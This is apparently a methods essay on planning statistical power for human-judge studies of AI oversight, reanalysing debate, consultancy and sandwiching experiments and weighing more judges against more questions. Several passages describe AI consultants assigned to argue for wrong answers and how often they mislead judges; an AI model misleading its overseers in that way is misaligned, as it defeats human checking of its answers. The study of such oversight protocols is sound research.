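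Uncertainty about the effect needs the same treatment as uncertainty about the variances. *What did we learn from forty years of research on semantic interference?* (2020) calculates the power of earlier language experiments three times, once with the average effect from a meta-analysis and once with each end of its interval. It concludes that most of the data sets had less than 80% power.

For the pessimistic run, the planner can use the pilot's high values of τ_J and τ_K and the smallest effect that would still matter. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which examines human ratings of language systems, simulates a high-variance and a low-variance case. Under typical assumptions, many common designs, such as three raters for each of 100 items, had too little power. Even with low variance, detecting a difference of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale required at least ten ratings for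 each of 100 items. The paper also warns that a simulation with identical raters might overstate power.

Testing five plans under three settings each (no effect, middle variances and pessimistic variances), with 1,000 runs per setting, requires 15,000 model fits. If each fit takes five seconds, that is about 21 hours on one processor core. A planner with less time can use 200 runs per setting to discard bad plans, then do the full 1,000 for the rest.

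### Reading a power surface

A power surface shows power for every combination of judges and sessions per judge. Contour lines on the surface join combinations with equal power. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues drew such surfaces for psychology and neuroscience in *Power Contours* (2020), with the number of participants on the horizontal axis and the number of trials on the vertical.

If the 80% power contour is vertical, only adding participants raises power. If it slopes, the researcher can trade participants for trials. In one data set, where people reacted to visual targets after a cue, reaching 80% power took either more than 20 people with fewer than 10 trials each or 8 people with more than 50 trials each. The contour bends at about 10 people and 20 trials each, a combination that keeps both numbers fairly low.

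Baker and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of participants and trials from eight existing data sets, which ranged from reaction times to brain scans. The number of trials affected power in all eight, because single trials varied more than people did. The squared standard error of the average is

σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N·k),

where N is the number of participants, k is the number of trials per participant, σ_b is the standard deviation between participants and σ_w is the standard deviation within a participant. The ratio σ_w/σ_b ranged from 1.3 to about 16. The two terms are equal when k is the square of this ratio, and beyond that point extra trials help less and less. The square is about 2 for the smallest ratio and over 250 for the largest.

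The data set most like an oversight study came from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which 504 people each chose 100 cards from good and bad decks. A study would need about 400 people for 80% power with five choices per person, but about 200 with 40 choices, and going from 40 choices to 100 made little further difference.

For judges who work under both protocols, τ_J² replaces σ_b² and 4σ² replaces σ_w². With σ² = 0.15 and τ_J = 10 points, the two terms contribute equally to the variance at 60 sessions per judge, so extra sessions remain useful even when each judge already has many. With τ_J = 20 points, they contribute equally at 15 sessions per judge.

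A surface for judges also depends on the number of questions. Six of the eight data sets used simple patterns such as checkerboards, which researchers can show repeatedly, but no judge can decide the same question twice. The number of questions limits the maximum power, as Baker and colleagues also note, so a planner should draw a separate surface for each of several values of K. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language production* does this for 20, 40 and 90 items, with between 12 and 96 participants each.

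The planner can then draw a line of equal cost on each surface and find the point on it with the highest power. The online tool by Baker and colleagues has a similar function. The user enters the cost of recruiting one participant as a number of trials, which would be 15 at $150 per judge and $10 per session. The tool then finds the smallest N × (k + 15) that reaches 80% power. Baker and colleagues advise caution with this function and don't recommend reusing their variances, even for studies with similar methods.

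In the gambling task that Baker and colleagues analysed, people preferred the bad decks at first and learned to prefer the good ones. When the choices were kept in order, power was high for the first 40 choices, fell almost to zero at around 60 choices, and reached 80% again by around 80 choices. Random subsets of choices hide this pattern. A planner who expects judges to learn or tire should therefore simulate a protocol effect that changes with session number.

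Noisy participants caused the other problem. In a data set of magnetic brain recordings, a few people with unusually variable responses made power lower than in simulations where everyone was equally variable. Some judges in an oversight study may guess. If one judge in ten guesses at random under both protocols, a true gap of ten points shrinks to nine, and the study needs about 23% more data to detect it.

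### Software

Most of the tools are packages for the programming language R that build on lme4, which fits mixed models. The package simr repeatedly simulates new data from a fitted model, refits the model and tests the effect, then counts the significant results. The package mixedpower works on the same principle. Kumle and colleagues explain in their tutorial how to use simulation to choose the number of both stimuli and participants.

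*Roleplay-doh* (2024) used simr to decide how many human judges should compare AI-simulated patients. Each counselor had built a pair of patients, one of which followed principles written by experts. In 300 simulated studies, five judges gave more than 80% power, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The model included random effects for judges but treated the counselors as fixed, so five judges are enough only for a conclusion about those counselors' patients.

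Simulation software can't correct a wrong effect size or variance. *Exploring the classical and numerical Delboeuf illusion*, an experiment on how people perceive size and number, used simr to find the sample size for a replication and took the predicted effect from its own results. Significant effects from small studies tend to be overestimates, so a sample size based on them tends to be too small. In simr and mixedpower, a variance that the pilot model estimates as zero stays zero in every simulated data set unless the user changes it.

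Both packages are convenient when the real study will look like the pilot but larger. To simulate dropout, grouped questions or judges who learn, planners usually have to write the loop themselves and use lme4 only to fit the model in step 6. *Tidy simulation* (2025) is a guide to writing such programs. Judd and colleagues' calculator and the tool by Baker and colleagues are faster, but neither simulates right and wrong verdicts from judges with unequal workloads.

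### The power analysis for 106 judges

For their second study, Recchia and colleagues used simulation to plan the number of judges. They estimated that 106 judges would give 90% power to detect an improvement of 4 correct answers out of 48, or about 8 percentage points, with a two-sided t-test on judges' scores.

With 53 judges in each group, a t-test has this power if scores have a standard deviation of about 13 points. The actual standard deviations were only 4 and 6 points, so the test could detect a difference of about 3 points, or one and a half questions, with the same power. Assuming 13 points was reasonable before the study, since the ten judges who worked without AI help had a standard deviation of 12. A pilot under the real protocols could have shown that scores vary less when judges see the same AI answers.

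Another advantage of the t-test is that it can't fail to converge. But it treats the 48 questions as fixed, so the power figure applies only to those questions. If the guidelines had no average effect over all questions of this kind, but their effect varied between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the test would still give a significant result about 27% of the time, given the observed spreads in scores. A simulation with no average effect would reveal this problem only if it let the effect vary between questions.

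### When the planned model doesn't fit

Recchia and colleagues' first study had 85% power to detect a small effect when testing whether judges with AI help were more accurate than the AI model alone. Comparing the two protocols takes more data because it involves two groups of about 96 judges each. That comparison has only about 28% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and reaches 80% power at about 0.4 standard deviations, or roughly 8 points of accuracy. A planner should therefore simulate each test that matters to the conclusion.

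Recchia and colleagues had planned mixed models with effects for judges and questions. The models of the probability judges gave to the correct answer produced singular fits, and the logistic models of right and wrong answers failed to converge. The team also reported simplified models that dropped the judge and question effects, topic, and two test scores.

Few sessions per judge can cause both problems. To estimate how much judges differ, the software has to separate real differences from chance, and with only four verdicts per judge, chance causes most of the variation in scores. If 20 judges each answer four questions and accuracy has an ICC of 0.10, then in about one study in six their scores will vary less than chance alone predicts. The best estimate of the judge variance is then zero, which the software reports as a singular fit. With 192 judges, this would rarely happen at an ICC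 of 0.10 but would happen in nearly one study in four at an ICC of 0.02.

Differences between judges in the protocol effect are even harder to estimate. A judge with four sessions has two under each protocol, so the judge's gain can take only five values, from −100 to +100 points in steps of 50. With τ_J = 10 points and σ² = 0.15, nearly half of studies with 20 such judges would give an estimate of zero for τ_J².

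Logistic models are also hard to fit when many judges get every question right. At an accuracy of 71%, about a quarter of judges will get all four right. A perfect score is compatible with any high level of skill, so the estimated spread in skill depends heavily on the assumed normal distribution. The fitting program may then fail to converge, which is more likely with complex models or grouping factors that have few levels. In the second study, the main mixed model had a singular fit for topic, which had only four levels.

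Dropping the judge effects makes the model easier to fit, but it means assuming that sessions from the same judge are independent. When each judge works under one protocol and the ICC is 0.10, this assumption raises the false-positive rate to about 9% with four sessions per judge, which does little harm. With 48 sessions per judge, the rate would rise to about 41%, which could ruin the study.

The second study's preregistration, the public plan that researchers file before collecting data, included rules for moving to simpler models, as Recchia and colleagues note in the version published at the AAAI conference. For a counterbalanced study, a planner could register these three steps:

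1. Fit the full model, with general and by-protocol effects for both judges and questions.
2. If it fails to converge or gives a singular fit, remove the correlations between the general and by-protocol effects.
3. If the problem remains, calculate the standard error directly from judges' and questions' average gains.

For the third step, the analyst calculates the variance of the average gain twice, once from the spread of gains between judges and once from the spread between questions. Both include session noise, so the analyst adds them and subtracts 4σ²/N. For the plan with 16 judges, 60 questions and 480 sessions, the calculation is

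0.0019 + 0.0019 − 0.00125 = 0.0025,

which gives a standard error of 5.0 points, the same as formula (b). With real data, the subtraction may go too far by chance, so the result should never be lower than the larger of the two variances. The test should use a t distribution with degrees of freedom one less than the number of judges or questions, whichever is smaller.

A singular fit that sets τ_J² or τ_K² to zero has the same effect as leaving that term out of the model, so the reported standard error may be too small. The fit still produces a p-value, but that is not enough reason to accept it and stop at step 1.

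The simulation should apply these rules automatically in every run and use the p-value from whichever step gives the final result. If the planner instead discards runs with fitting problems, the power estimate will describe only the data sets that were easy to fit. Running the planned code on simulated data can also expose mistakes in the plan. The preregistration for Recchia and colleagues' first study nested judges within protocols as a random effect, although protocol was already a fixed effect in nearly all the models. They corrected this after registration and report that the correction made no meaningful difference to the results.

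## Debate and consultancy studies: more judges or more questions

Between 2023 and 2025, three teams compared debate with consultancy using human judges, and each reported that debate led by about ten percentage points. The teams divided their sessions between judges and questions very differently.

| Study | Judges | Questions | Sessions | Sessions per judge | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
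|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | 19 | about 107 in debates, 61 in consultancies | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | 13 | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI advisers | 19 | about 75 in debates, 76 in consultancies | 87 debates, 76 consultancies | 9 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 47 | 953 | 45 | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 68, later 51 | 121 | 448 of each | 7 consultancies, 9 debates | 70% | 60% |

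The question counts in the first two rows are calculated from the average number of sessions per question that Michael and colleagues report. The AI advisers in the three studies were GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced them, so the accuracies may not hold for current advisers.

With GPT-4 as the adviser, consultancy led debate by two points, but 163 sessions are too few to distinguish the two protocols. Even if all sessions were independent, the 95% interval for debate's lead would run from about −15 to +11 points, which includes debate's ten-point lead with human advisers.

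### Who judged what

A judge who has heard one debate about a story already knows part of the plot, so Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story. The 19 participants also served as debaters and consultants, and those who had read a story could not judge questions about it. On average, each participant judged about eight human debates and five human consultancies.

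That study's main test treats all 250 sessions with human advisers as independent when it compares the two percentages, and gives p = 0.04. On that assumption, the standard error is about 5.4 points, and 70% of the variance comes from the 96 consultancies. One more consultancy would have reduced the variance more than three times as much as one more debate, and needed one expert instead of two. Splitting the same 250 sessions into 136 consultancies and 114 debates would have reduced the standard error to 5.1 points, the same as collecting 11% more data in the original proportions. There were fewer consultancies because the team developed that baseline only in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates.

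Khan and colleagues came much closer to a crossed design. Their 953 sessions cover nearly all of the 987 possible pairings of 21 judges with 47 questions. Debate and consultancy each had a static and an interactive version, making four protocols. Every question received between four and eight verdicts under each protocol, and each judge's sessions were split roughly evenly among the protocols. Differences in judges' general skill and in question difficulty therefore largely cancel out when the protocols are compared, as in a counterbalanced design.

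Debate's lead was significant in the static version (p = 0.001) and barely so in the interactive one (p = 0.048). If those tests treated sessions as independent, accounting for even slight variation in the protocol effect between judges or questions would push the interactive p-value above 0.05.

For each consultancy session, chance decided whether the consultant argued for the right or the wrong answer. A judge with 22 consultancies could easily get 7 honest consultants or 15, and honest ones are easier to judge. When comparing judges, Khan and colleagues corrected for this by taking the average of each judge's accuracy with honest consultants and their accuracy with dishonest ones. A planner can prevent the problem at no extra cost by giving every judge equal numbers of both. If judges are right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 65% with dishonest ones, an even split removes about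 9% of the variance of consultancy results.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, an AI model picked up to 15 claims for each judge that resembled survey questions about COVID-19 the judge had answered, so the claims were not random and varied between judges. Each claim appeared in about seven sessions across the two protocols, so the data could have supported a rough estimate of how much claims differed.

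### How much the gain from debate varied

Michael and colleagues directly estimated how much the protocol effect varies between judges. To check their main result, they fitted a model that gives each judge a general skill and an additional skill specific to each setting, such as human consultancy or AI debate. Debate's lead over consultancy with human advisers remained just significant, at p = 0.0487.

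The variance of the additional skill for human consultancy is 0.3 in log-odds, which gives a standard deviation of 0.55. At an accuracy of 74%, that standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, so the judge-by-protocol standard deviation τ_J is also about 10 points.

This estimate is very uncertain. With eight debates and five consultancies per judge, chance alone would spread the observed gains by about 23 points, so the data are compatible with a true τ_J of zero or of 20 points. The model also uses human debate as its reference and fixes the additional variance there at zero, so it can detect more variation between judges in consultancy than in debate, but not less.

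The plots of individual judges by Khan and colleagues don't have that limitation. They show a smaller spread between judges in debate than in consultancy, in both accuracy and calibration (how well a judge's stated confidence matches the judge's accuracy). Since the extra spread in consultancy comes from dishonest consultants, the gain from debate probably varies between judges too. Judges who are often fooled by dishonest consultants can gain much more from a second adviser than judges who rarely are.

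Accuracy also varies less across questions in debate than in consultancy, but the contrast is smaller. The effect of debate could still differ from question to question. Suppose that half of the questions have an accuracy of 95% with debate and 80% with consultancy, and the other half have the reverse. The spread across questions is then the same under both protocols, but debate raises accuracy by 15 points on half of the questions and lowers it by 15 points on the rest. Estimating τ_K, the question-by-protocol standard deviation, requires the difference between the protocols on each question.

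Michael and colleagues also looked for question effects by comparing the variance of verdicts within questions to the overall variance. If some questions were much harder than others, verdicts on the same question would tend to agree, and the variance within questions would be lower. For human debates, the variance was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall, and for human consultancies it was 0.21 and 0.20. They found no clear evidence that the choice of question strongly determines the outcome.

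The check could have detected only a very large effect. At most about 48 questions had more than one human debate, so the within-question variance of 0.15 has a standard error of at least 0.03. An intraclass correlation of 0.10 would have lowered that variance by only 0.013. The check also concerns how hard the questions are in general, so it is weak evidence about whether debate helps more on some questions than on others.

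If the dataset that Michael and colleagues released identifies judges and questions in both protocols, an analyst could use it to improve on the earlier analysis by fitting a model with a separate question-by-protocol term. Questions that appeared in both debates and consultancies would supply most of the information about that term.

Khan and colleagues combined several judges' verdicts on the same question by adding up the confidence they placed on each answer and taking the answer with the higher total. This raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of five judges who are each right 88% of the time would be right about 99% of the time. The combined verdicts came close to that, so judges in debates seem to have made most of their errors on different questions.

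The researchers leave open whether combining verdicts mainly corrects mistakes by judges or by debaters. The difference matters to anyone planning to use oversight as well as study it. Assigning several judges to one question can correct the verdict on that question, but it adds little to an estimate of how debate performs on others.

### Doubling the judges or the questions

The next table shows estimates of what each study would have gained from twice as many judges or twice as many questions. Either change also doubles the number of sessions, and every judge and every question still appears under both protocols. The standard errors are based on the variance that independent sessions would give, plus τ_J²/J and τ_K²/K. This slightly overstates them, because the variance of single verdicts already includes some variation between judges and questions.

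The table uses 84 questions for Michael and colleagues, the average of the different numbers they used in debates and consultancies. For Rahman and colleagues, it uses the 51 judges who worked under both protocols. The values of τ_J and τ_K are assumptions, and the second half of the table swaps them.

| Study | Independent sessions | With judge and question variation | Twice the judges | Twice the questions |
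|---|---|---|---|---|
| **τ_J = 10 points, τ_K = 20 points** | | | | |
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | 5.4 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Khan and colleagues | 2.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| **τ_J = 20 points, τ_K = 10 points** | | | | |
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | 5.4 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Khan and colleagues | 2.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
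| Rahman and colleagues | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

(All figures are standard errors in percentage points.)

Doubling an input halves its term in the variance. Twice the questions is therefore the better choice when τ_K²/K is larger than τ_J²/J, or equivalently when

τ_K/τ_J > √(K/J).

The right-hand side is 2.1 for Michael and colleagues' study and 1.5 for the other two. All three studies had more questions than judges, so adding questions is better only if debate's benefit varies considerably more between questions than between judges. If it varies equally between the two, doubling the judges is better in all three studies.

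The table leaves out prices, which could decide the choice here between more judges and more questions. With τ_J at 10 points and τ_K at 20, the two options never differ by more than 0.2 points, so a planner should buy the cheaper one. If judges vary more than questions, the difference is large enough to justify paying extra for judges.

In Michael and colleagues' study, the number of sessions matters more than the choice between judges and questions. Session noise makes up about three quarters of the variance in the first half of the table. On those assumptions, the ten-point lead is 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it would not be significant. Reaching 80% power for a ten-point effect would take about three times as many judges, questions and sessions. Each human debate took roughly two person-hours, so the extra 500 sessions would have taken about 1,000 person-hours if consultancies took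 as long. The new participants could also have worked as debaters.

On the same assumptions, debate's lead in the other two studies remains significant, at 2.3 and 2.6 standard errors. Agreement across all three studies is better evidence than any single p-value because each used different judges. But two of the studies took their stories from the same dataset, so the evidence covers fewer kinds of question than one might expect from three studies.

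#### Other comparisons in the same studies

The best split between judges and questions can change with the research aim, even when the data are the same. In the model by Michael and colleagues, judges' additional skill with GPT-4 as the adviser has a variance of 2.8 in consultancy and 0.6 in debate. Converted to accuracy, these variances imply that the difference between the two AI protocols has a standard deviation of about 27 points across judges.

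If all 19 participants judged equally often, the standard error of the AI comparison would be about 8.3 points. Doubling the number of judges would lower it to 6.1, and doubling the number of questions would lower it to 7.3. The variance of 2.8 may be far off because it comes from only 76 consultancies, about four per judge. But if it is even roughly right, adding judges would have made the AI comparison more precise than adding questions, while either change would have helped the comparison with human advisers almost equally.

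Rahman and colleagues also asked whether debate helps some judges more than others. Debate's lead was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 4.7 points among sceptics, but this 10.5-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If sessions are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and a study would need nearly three times as many sessions to detect a gap of this size with 80% power.

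Those sessions should come mostly from new judges, because an unusual judge changes debate's lead in only one camp and so shifts the gap between the camps. A claim on which debate happens to help raises the lead in both camps, so its effect on the gap largely cancels out.

Each of the 507 judges in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues made only one decision, so adding a judge is the same as adding a session. Even if only two protocols had split all 507 decisions, session noise would give the difference between them a standard error of about 3.8 points at an accuracy of 75%. Variation across the 100 subtopics would contribute a standard error of only about 2 points if τ_K were 20 points. More judges would therefore have helped more than more subtopics.

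### Where more questions come from

A dataset may not contain enough usable questions to double the number in a study. After filtering their dataset and allowing one question per story, Khan and colleagues had 200 usable questions for human judges. Trial runs used 144 of them, which left at most 56 for the main test, and the team included 47. Doubling that number would have required weaker filters, a second dataset or fewer trial runs.

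New judges would have eased this shortage, because they had not seen any of the stories. A second group of 21 judges could have taken the 144 trial questions along with the original 47. This would be especially cheap for the static protocols, because the transcripts already exist. When a judge can use each question only once, recruiting more judges can also increase the number of usable questions.

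A planner could also use data from the trial runs. Khan and colleagues pooled them with the main test, which gave 3,315 judgments on 191 questions, and found comparable results. Accuracy with static debate was between 86% and 92% in every experiment, and debate beat consultancy in each one that tested both.

If the same 21 judges did all of this work, and τ_J is 10 points and τ_K is 20 as before, pooling lowers the standard error from 4.4 to about 2.9 points. Differences between judges then account for more than half of the remaining variance, so any additional budget should go to more judges. The pooled estimate is harder to interpret than the original because it averages over several versions of each protocol rather than describing a single version.

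Questions on a new topic can add more than the same number of new questions on an old one. The version of the study that Rahman and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025 includes human judgments of claims about climate change as well as COVID-19. In that version, debate led by between 4 and 10 points across the two topics. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the 4-point lead was presumably on climate change.

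The six-point gap may be partly chance, but it could also mean that debate's benefit depends on the topic. More COVID-19 claims would have made the COVID-19 estimate more precise but would not have revealed this possibility. Two topics are still too few to estimate how much the benefit varies between topics, just as two judges are too few to estimate variation between people.

### Selection and order

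Some errors stay the same size however many judges and questions a study has. Rahman and colleagues introduced one such error by selecting 51 of the 68 consultancy judges for the debates. Suppose the 17 excluded judges had been ten points less accurate than the others. They did about a quarter of the consultancies, so they would have lowered the consultancy average by 2.5 points and made debate look 2.5 points better by comparison. With twice as many judges and the same selection rule, the bias would still be 2.5 points.

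More questions wouldn't help either, because each new claim would still go to the full group in consultancy and to the selected group in debate. Nor would they remove the advantage of practice that judges gained by doing all the consultancies first, since extra sessions in the same order would repeat it.

A larger study can even make the problem worse. Suppose debate has no real benefit, but selection and practice together raise its measured accuracy by three points. With a standard error of 3.9 points, the difference would be significant about 12% of the time. With four times as many judges, claims and sessions, it would be significant about 34% of the time.

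Judges also gave a verdict before they heard any advice, which allows a partial correction. Their initial accuracy was 63.2% in the debate phase and 61.4% in the consultancy phase. Accuracy then rose by 6.9 points with debate and fell by 1.4 points with consultancy. This correction reduces debate's lead from 10.1 points to 8.3. It removes differences in what judges already believed about the claims, but not differences in how well they assess arguments.

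Comparing only the 51 judges who did both debate and consultancy removes the difference in who took part, but introduces a smaller bias in the opposite direction. The researchers selected these judges for their work in the consultancies, so some of them probably had unusually good sessions. Their consultancy results would then overstate their usual performance and make debate's lead look too small.

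An extra round of consultancies after the debates could test for practice effects. If each of the 51 judges did five more, the comparison of early and late consultancies would have a standard error of about 4 points, so it could reveal only a large effect. Mixing debates and consultancies from the start would have made this test unnecessary.

The other two studies give some reason to think that order does not explain all of debate's lead. Michael and colleagues used the opposite order, with most of the practice on human debates coming before the first consultancy, and found a similar difference, though unfamiliarity with consultancy may have exaggerated debate's lead. Khan and colleagues tested the same judges on all four protocols over the same four weeks and gave no feedback after the initial training, so their ten-point lead is the least likely to be affected by selection and practice.

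### Advisers who could not argue for a wrong answer

A comparison also needs a situation in which debate could help. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two studies using questions from the same reading dataset, but found no significant benefit from one- or two-turn debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that the results differed partly because judges in the earlier studies could skim the story for 90 seconds and may have relied on that more than on the arguments, and partly because debaters had little or no chance to answer each other. Adding judges would have given a more precise estimate of the effect of this weak form of debate without making the debates stronger.

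A group at New York University tried debate with a wider gap in expertise between judges and AI advisers. The judges had no programming experience and had to decide what a short piece of code would output. The advisers argued for one of two answers, and judges could search the web. Five people who had judged debates for Khan and colleagues took part in two pilots. In each pilot, they worked on the same four questions, with each person judging two debates and two consultancies.

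With 20 sessions per pilot, a comparison of the protocols would have had a standard error of about 18 points, but the group stopped for other reasons. In the first pilot, which used easy questions, the AI models argued badly for wrong answers. One question asked how many sentences in a text began with the word "I", when the text was "Hello world". The consultant defending the answer 1 resorted to an abstract, metaphorical reading of the code, and the judge saw through it. In a debate on another question, an adviser admitted that its own answer was implausible.

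For the second pilot, the group chose much harder questions and another model. This time the advisers made too many mistakes, even when they defended the right answer. Judges still did so well in consultancy that the researchers doubted whether the test was valid. If a consultant can't mislead judges, a second adviser has little to correct, and even a perfect protocol would be hard to distinguish from the baseline.

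GPT-4 had a similar weakness in Michael and colleagues' study. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. More judges would have made the comparison between AI debate and AI consultancy more precise, but the results would still have come from a model that was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

A planner can check for this with a pilot of 20 sessions in which AI consultants argue for the wrong answer. Human consultants in the same study deceived judges in 40% of such sessions. If AI consultants were equally persuasive, they would succeed in four or fewer of the 20 sessions only about 5% of the time. If their success rate were only 10%, this would happen about 96% of the time. The pilot is therefore large enough to tell these two cases apart, and a planner who sees four or fewer successes should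 look for better advisers before buying more judges or questions.

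## Sandwiching studies: more judges or more questions

In a sandwiching study, experts supply the correct answers, and writing and checking questions can take much of their time. The question may then be the most expensive unit in the budget. But once an expert has spent an hour settling an answer, the study can use it for every judge who gets that question.

Open-ended tasks differ because grading them can add to the cost of each session. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert works with a model to write a software requirements document, without help from the expert evaluator. If human experts graded every document, at 30 minutes each and $80 an hour, each session would cost another $40, and expert time would limit the number of sessions.

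### Four judges and 100 questions

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first sandwiching experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They avoided the cost of experts by using two datasets with known answers. MMLU contains exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY is the reading test that later debate studies also used. Judges had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read a story of about 5,000 words. They could question an AI assistant however they liked.

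For each dataset, five people answered the same 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person per dataset from the results because that person scored far higher without the assistant than the other four did (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY).

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
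| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Judges with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined verdict of four judges with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Judges gained 18 points from the model on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. Suppose this gain varies between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, and success rates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the MMLU gain is then about 6.7 points, and more than half of the variance comes from having only four judges. In a test based on the number of judges, a gain must be about 3.2 standard errors to be significant. The QuALITY gain is large enough, but the MMLU gain is only 2.7 standard errors.

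Four more judges would have lowered the standard error to 5.4 points, and twice as many questions would have lowered it to 5.9. The team could also have lowered it to about 5.7 without spending more by having half of the judges swap the two sets of questions, so that an easy set in either condition couldn't distort the comparison.

Adding judges would also have been cheap. The recruitment company paid at least $20 an hour, and at that rate a judge who used all five minutes on each of 200 QuALITY questions would have earned about $330. Bowman and colleagues chose to focus on the quality of the work instead, and their judges sent them pages of comments on how they had used the model.

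Leaving out the two strongest people probably made the gains look larger, since someone who already scores 84% can gain at most 16 points. If both had gained nothing from the model, including them would have cut the average gain from 18 to 15 points on MMLU and from 28 to 23 on QuALITY. Excluding them was reasonable because sandwiching requires judges who know less than the model, but with five judges, one such exclusion can change the result by several points. A screening test on separate questions would have determined who was eligible before the study began.

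### Did the judges catch the model's mistakes?

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these data to find out how the judges had beaten the model. On MMLU, judges sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. A replication dataset from the same team showed a larger difference, 3.6 against 5.8. On QuALITY, the number of messages was unrelated to whether judges got the answer right.

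They suggest that MMLU judges may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The published accuracies fit this explanation well. Judges alone were right 57% of the time with four options, which is what they would score if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the others. If they then took the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, their accuracy would be

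0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75,

which is exactly what they achieved. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, five points below the actual figure, so judges there seem to have done more than defer. The calculation does assume that the model was as accurate on questions the judges didn't know as on the others. If it was less accurate on those, deferring would not have been enough.

The message counts are weaker evidence, because people probably ask more about hard questions. Recchia and colleagues also treated about 400 conversations as independent, although they came from four judges and 100 questions. Since all four judges answered the same questions, an analyst could remove the effect of difficulty by checking, question by question, whether the judge who asked more was more often wrong.

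### Four questions each, or the same 48 for everyone

For their own two studies, Recchia and colleagues wanted questions on which judges knew little that the model didn't. They chose questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, each with two possible answers. In both studies, the model's own answer was right on exactly 75% of the questions, and judges knew it was usually but not always right.

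In Study 1, all judges could question GPT-3.5 freely, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. In Study 2, all judges checked GPT-4's answers online, and half also had its list of research questions for each answer.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 192 | 106 |
| Distinct questions | 192 | 48 |
| Questions per judge | 4 | 48 |
| Judges per question | 4 | 106 |
| Sessions | 768 | 5,088 |
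| Questions the model got wrong | 48 | 12 |
| Accuracy with the extra help | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy without it | 69% | 74% |
| Standard error of the difference, same questions | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |

(The standard errors are calculated from the reported intervals and standard deviations, with 53 judges per group in Study 2.)

Neither kind of help significantly raised overall accuracy. In Study 1, judges improved from 55% before talking to the model to 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by always accepting its answer. In Study 2, both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong.

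The four-point difference in Study 1 has a 95% interval from about −2 to +10 points. This doesn't rule out a useful benefit, even one as large as debate's lead over consultancy in the studies that found such a lead.

Study 2 looks far more precise than Study 1, but only for its own 48 questions. If the benefit of either kind of help varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for questions in general is 3.2 points in Study 1 and 3.1 in Study 2. Study 2 had more than six times as many sessions and cost about $89,000 in basic pay, compared with about £3,500 for Study 1.

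Study 1 could include 192 questions partly because a computer program wrote the Lojban ones. The program generated grammatical sentences and scrambled copies, a second program checked both, and judges had to pick the grammatical sentence. For Study 2, one expert wrote realistic translation questions and another checked them. Generating questions by program is cheaper, but it works only where software can verify the answer.

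### More judges for the same 48 questions

Judges' scores in Study 2 had standard deviations of 6 points with the research questions and 4 without. With 53 judges in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.06²/53 + 0.04²/53) = 0.010.

Judges scored about one point lower with the research questions, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +1 points. The research questions almost certainly didn't help judges answer more than one extra question correctly out of these 48.

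The next table shows how other designs would have changed the standard error for questions in general, assuming a new question costs $267, as in the earlier example of expert prices, and a judge earns the basic $840 for 48 questions. With 96 questions, each judge would answer one of two sets of 48, and each set would go to equal numbers of judges in both groups.

| Judges | Distinct questions | Effect varies by 10 points between questions | Effect varies by 20 points | Change in cost |
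|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 48 | 1.8 | 3.1 | as run |
| 212 | 48 | 1.6 | 3.0 | +$89,000 |
| 106 | 96 | 1.4 | 2.3 | +$12,800 |
| 54 | 96 | 1.7 | 2.5 | −$31,000 |

(Standard errors are in percentage points.)

Doubling the number of questions would have improved precision much more than doubling the number of judges, at a seventh of the price and with no extra work for each judge. Doubling the judges would have improved it hardly at all. The last design has about half as many judges as the real study and would have been at least as precise. At these prices, the formula for the best number of judges per question gives 12 if the effect varies by 20 points and 24 if it varies by 10, far below the 106 that each question got.

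Some studies have even fewer items. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), 56 people evaluated AI responses to questions about the same seven videos, using different versions of an interface. If a version's effect on accuracy varied between videos with a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimated average effect would have a standard error of at least 7.6 points, however many people took part.

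### Only 12 questions test whether judges catch errors

A judge can get a question right by accepting a correct answer from the model or by rejecting a wrong one. Oversight is mainly about the second ability, which only 12 of the 48 questions in Study 2 tested.

Overall accuracy mixes the two. If judges correct a share c of the model's wrong answers and reject a share r of its right ones, their accuracy is

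0.75 × (1 − r) + 0.25 × c.

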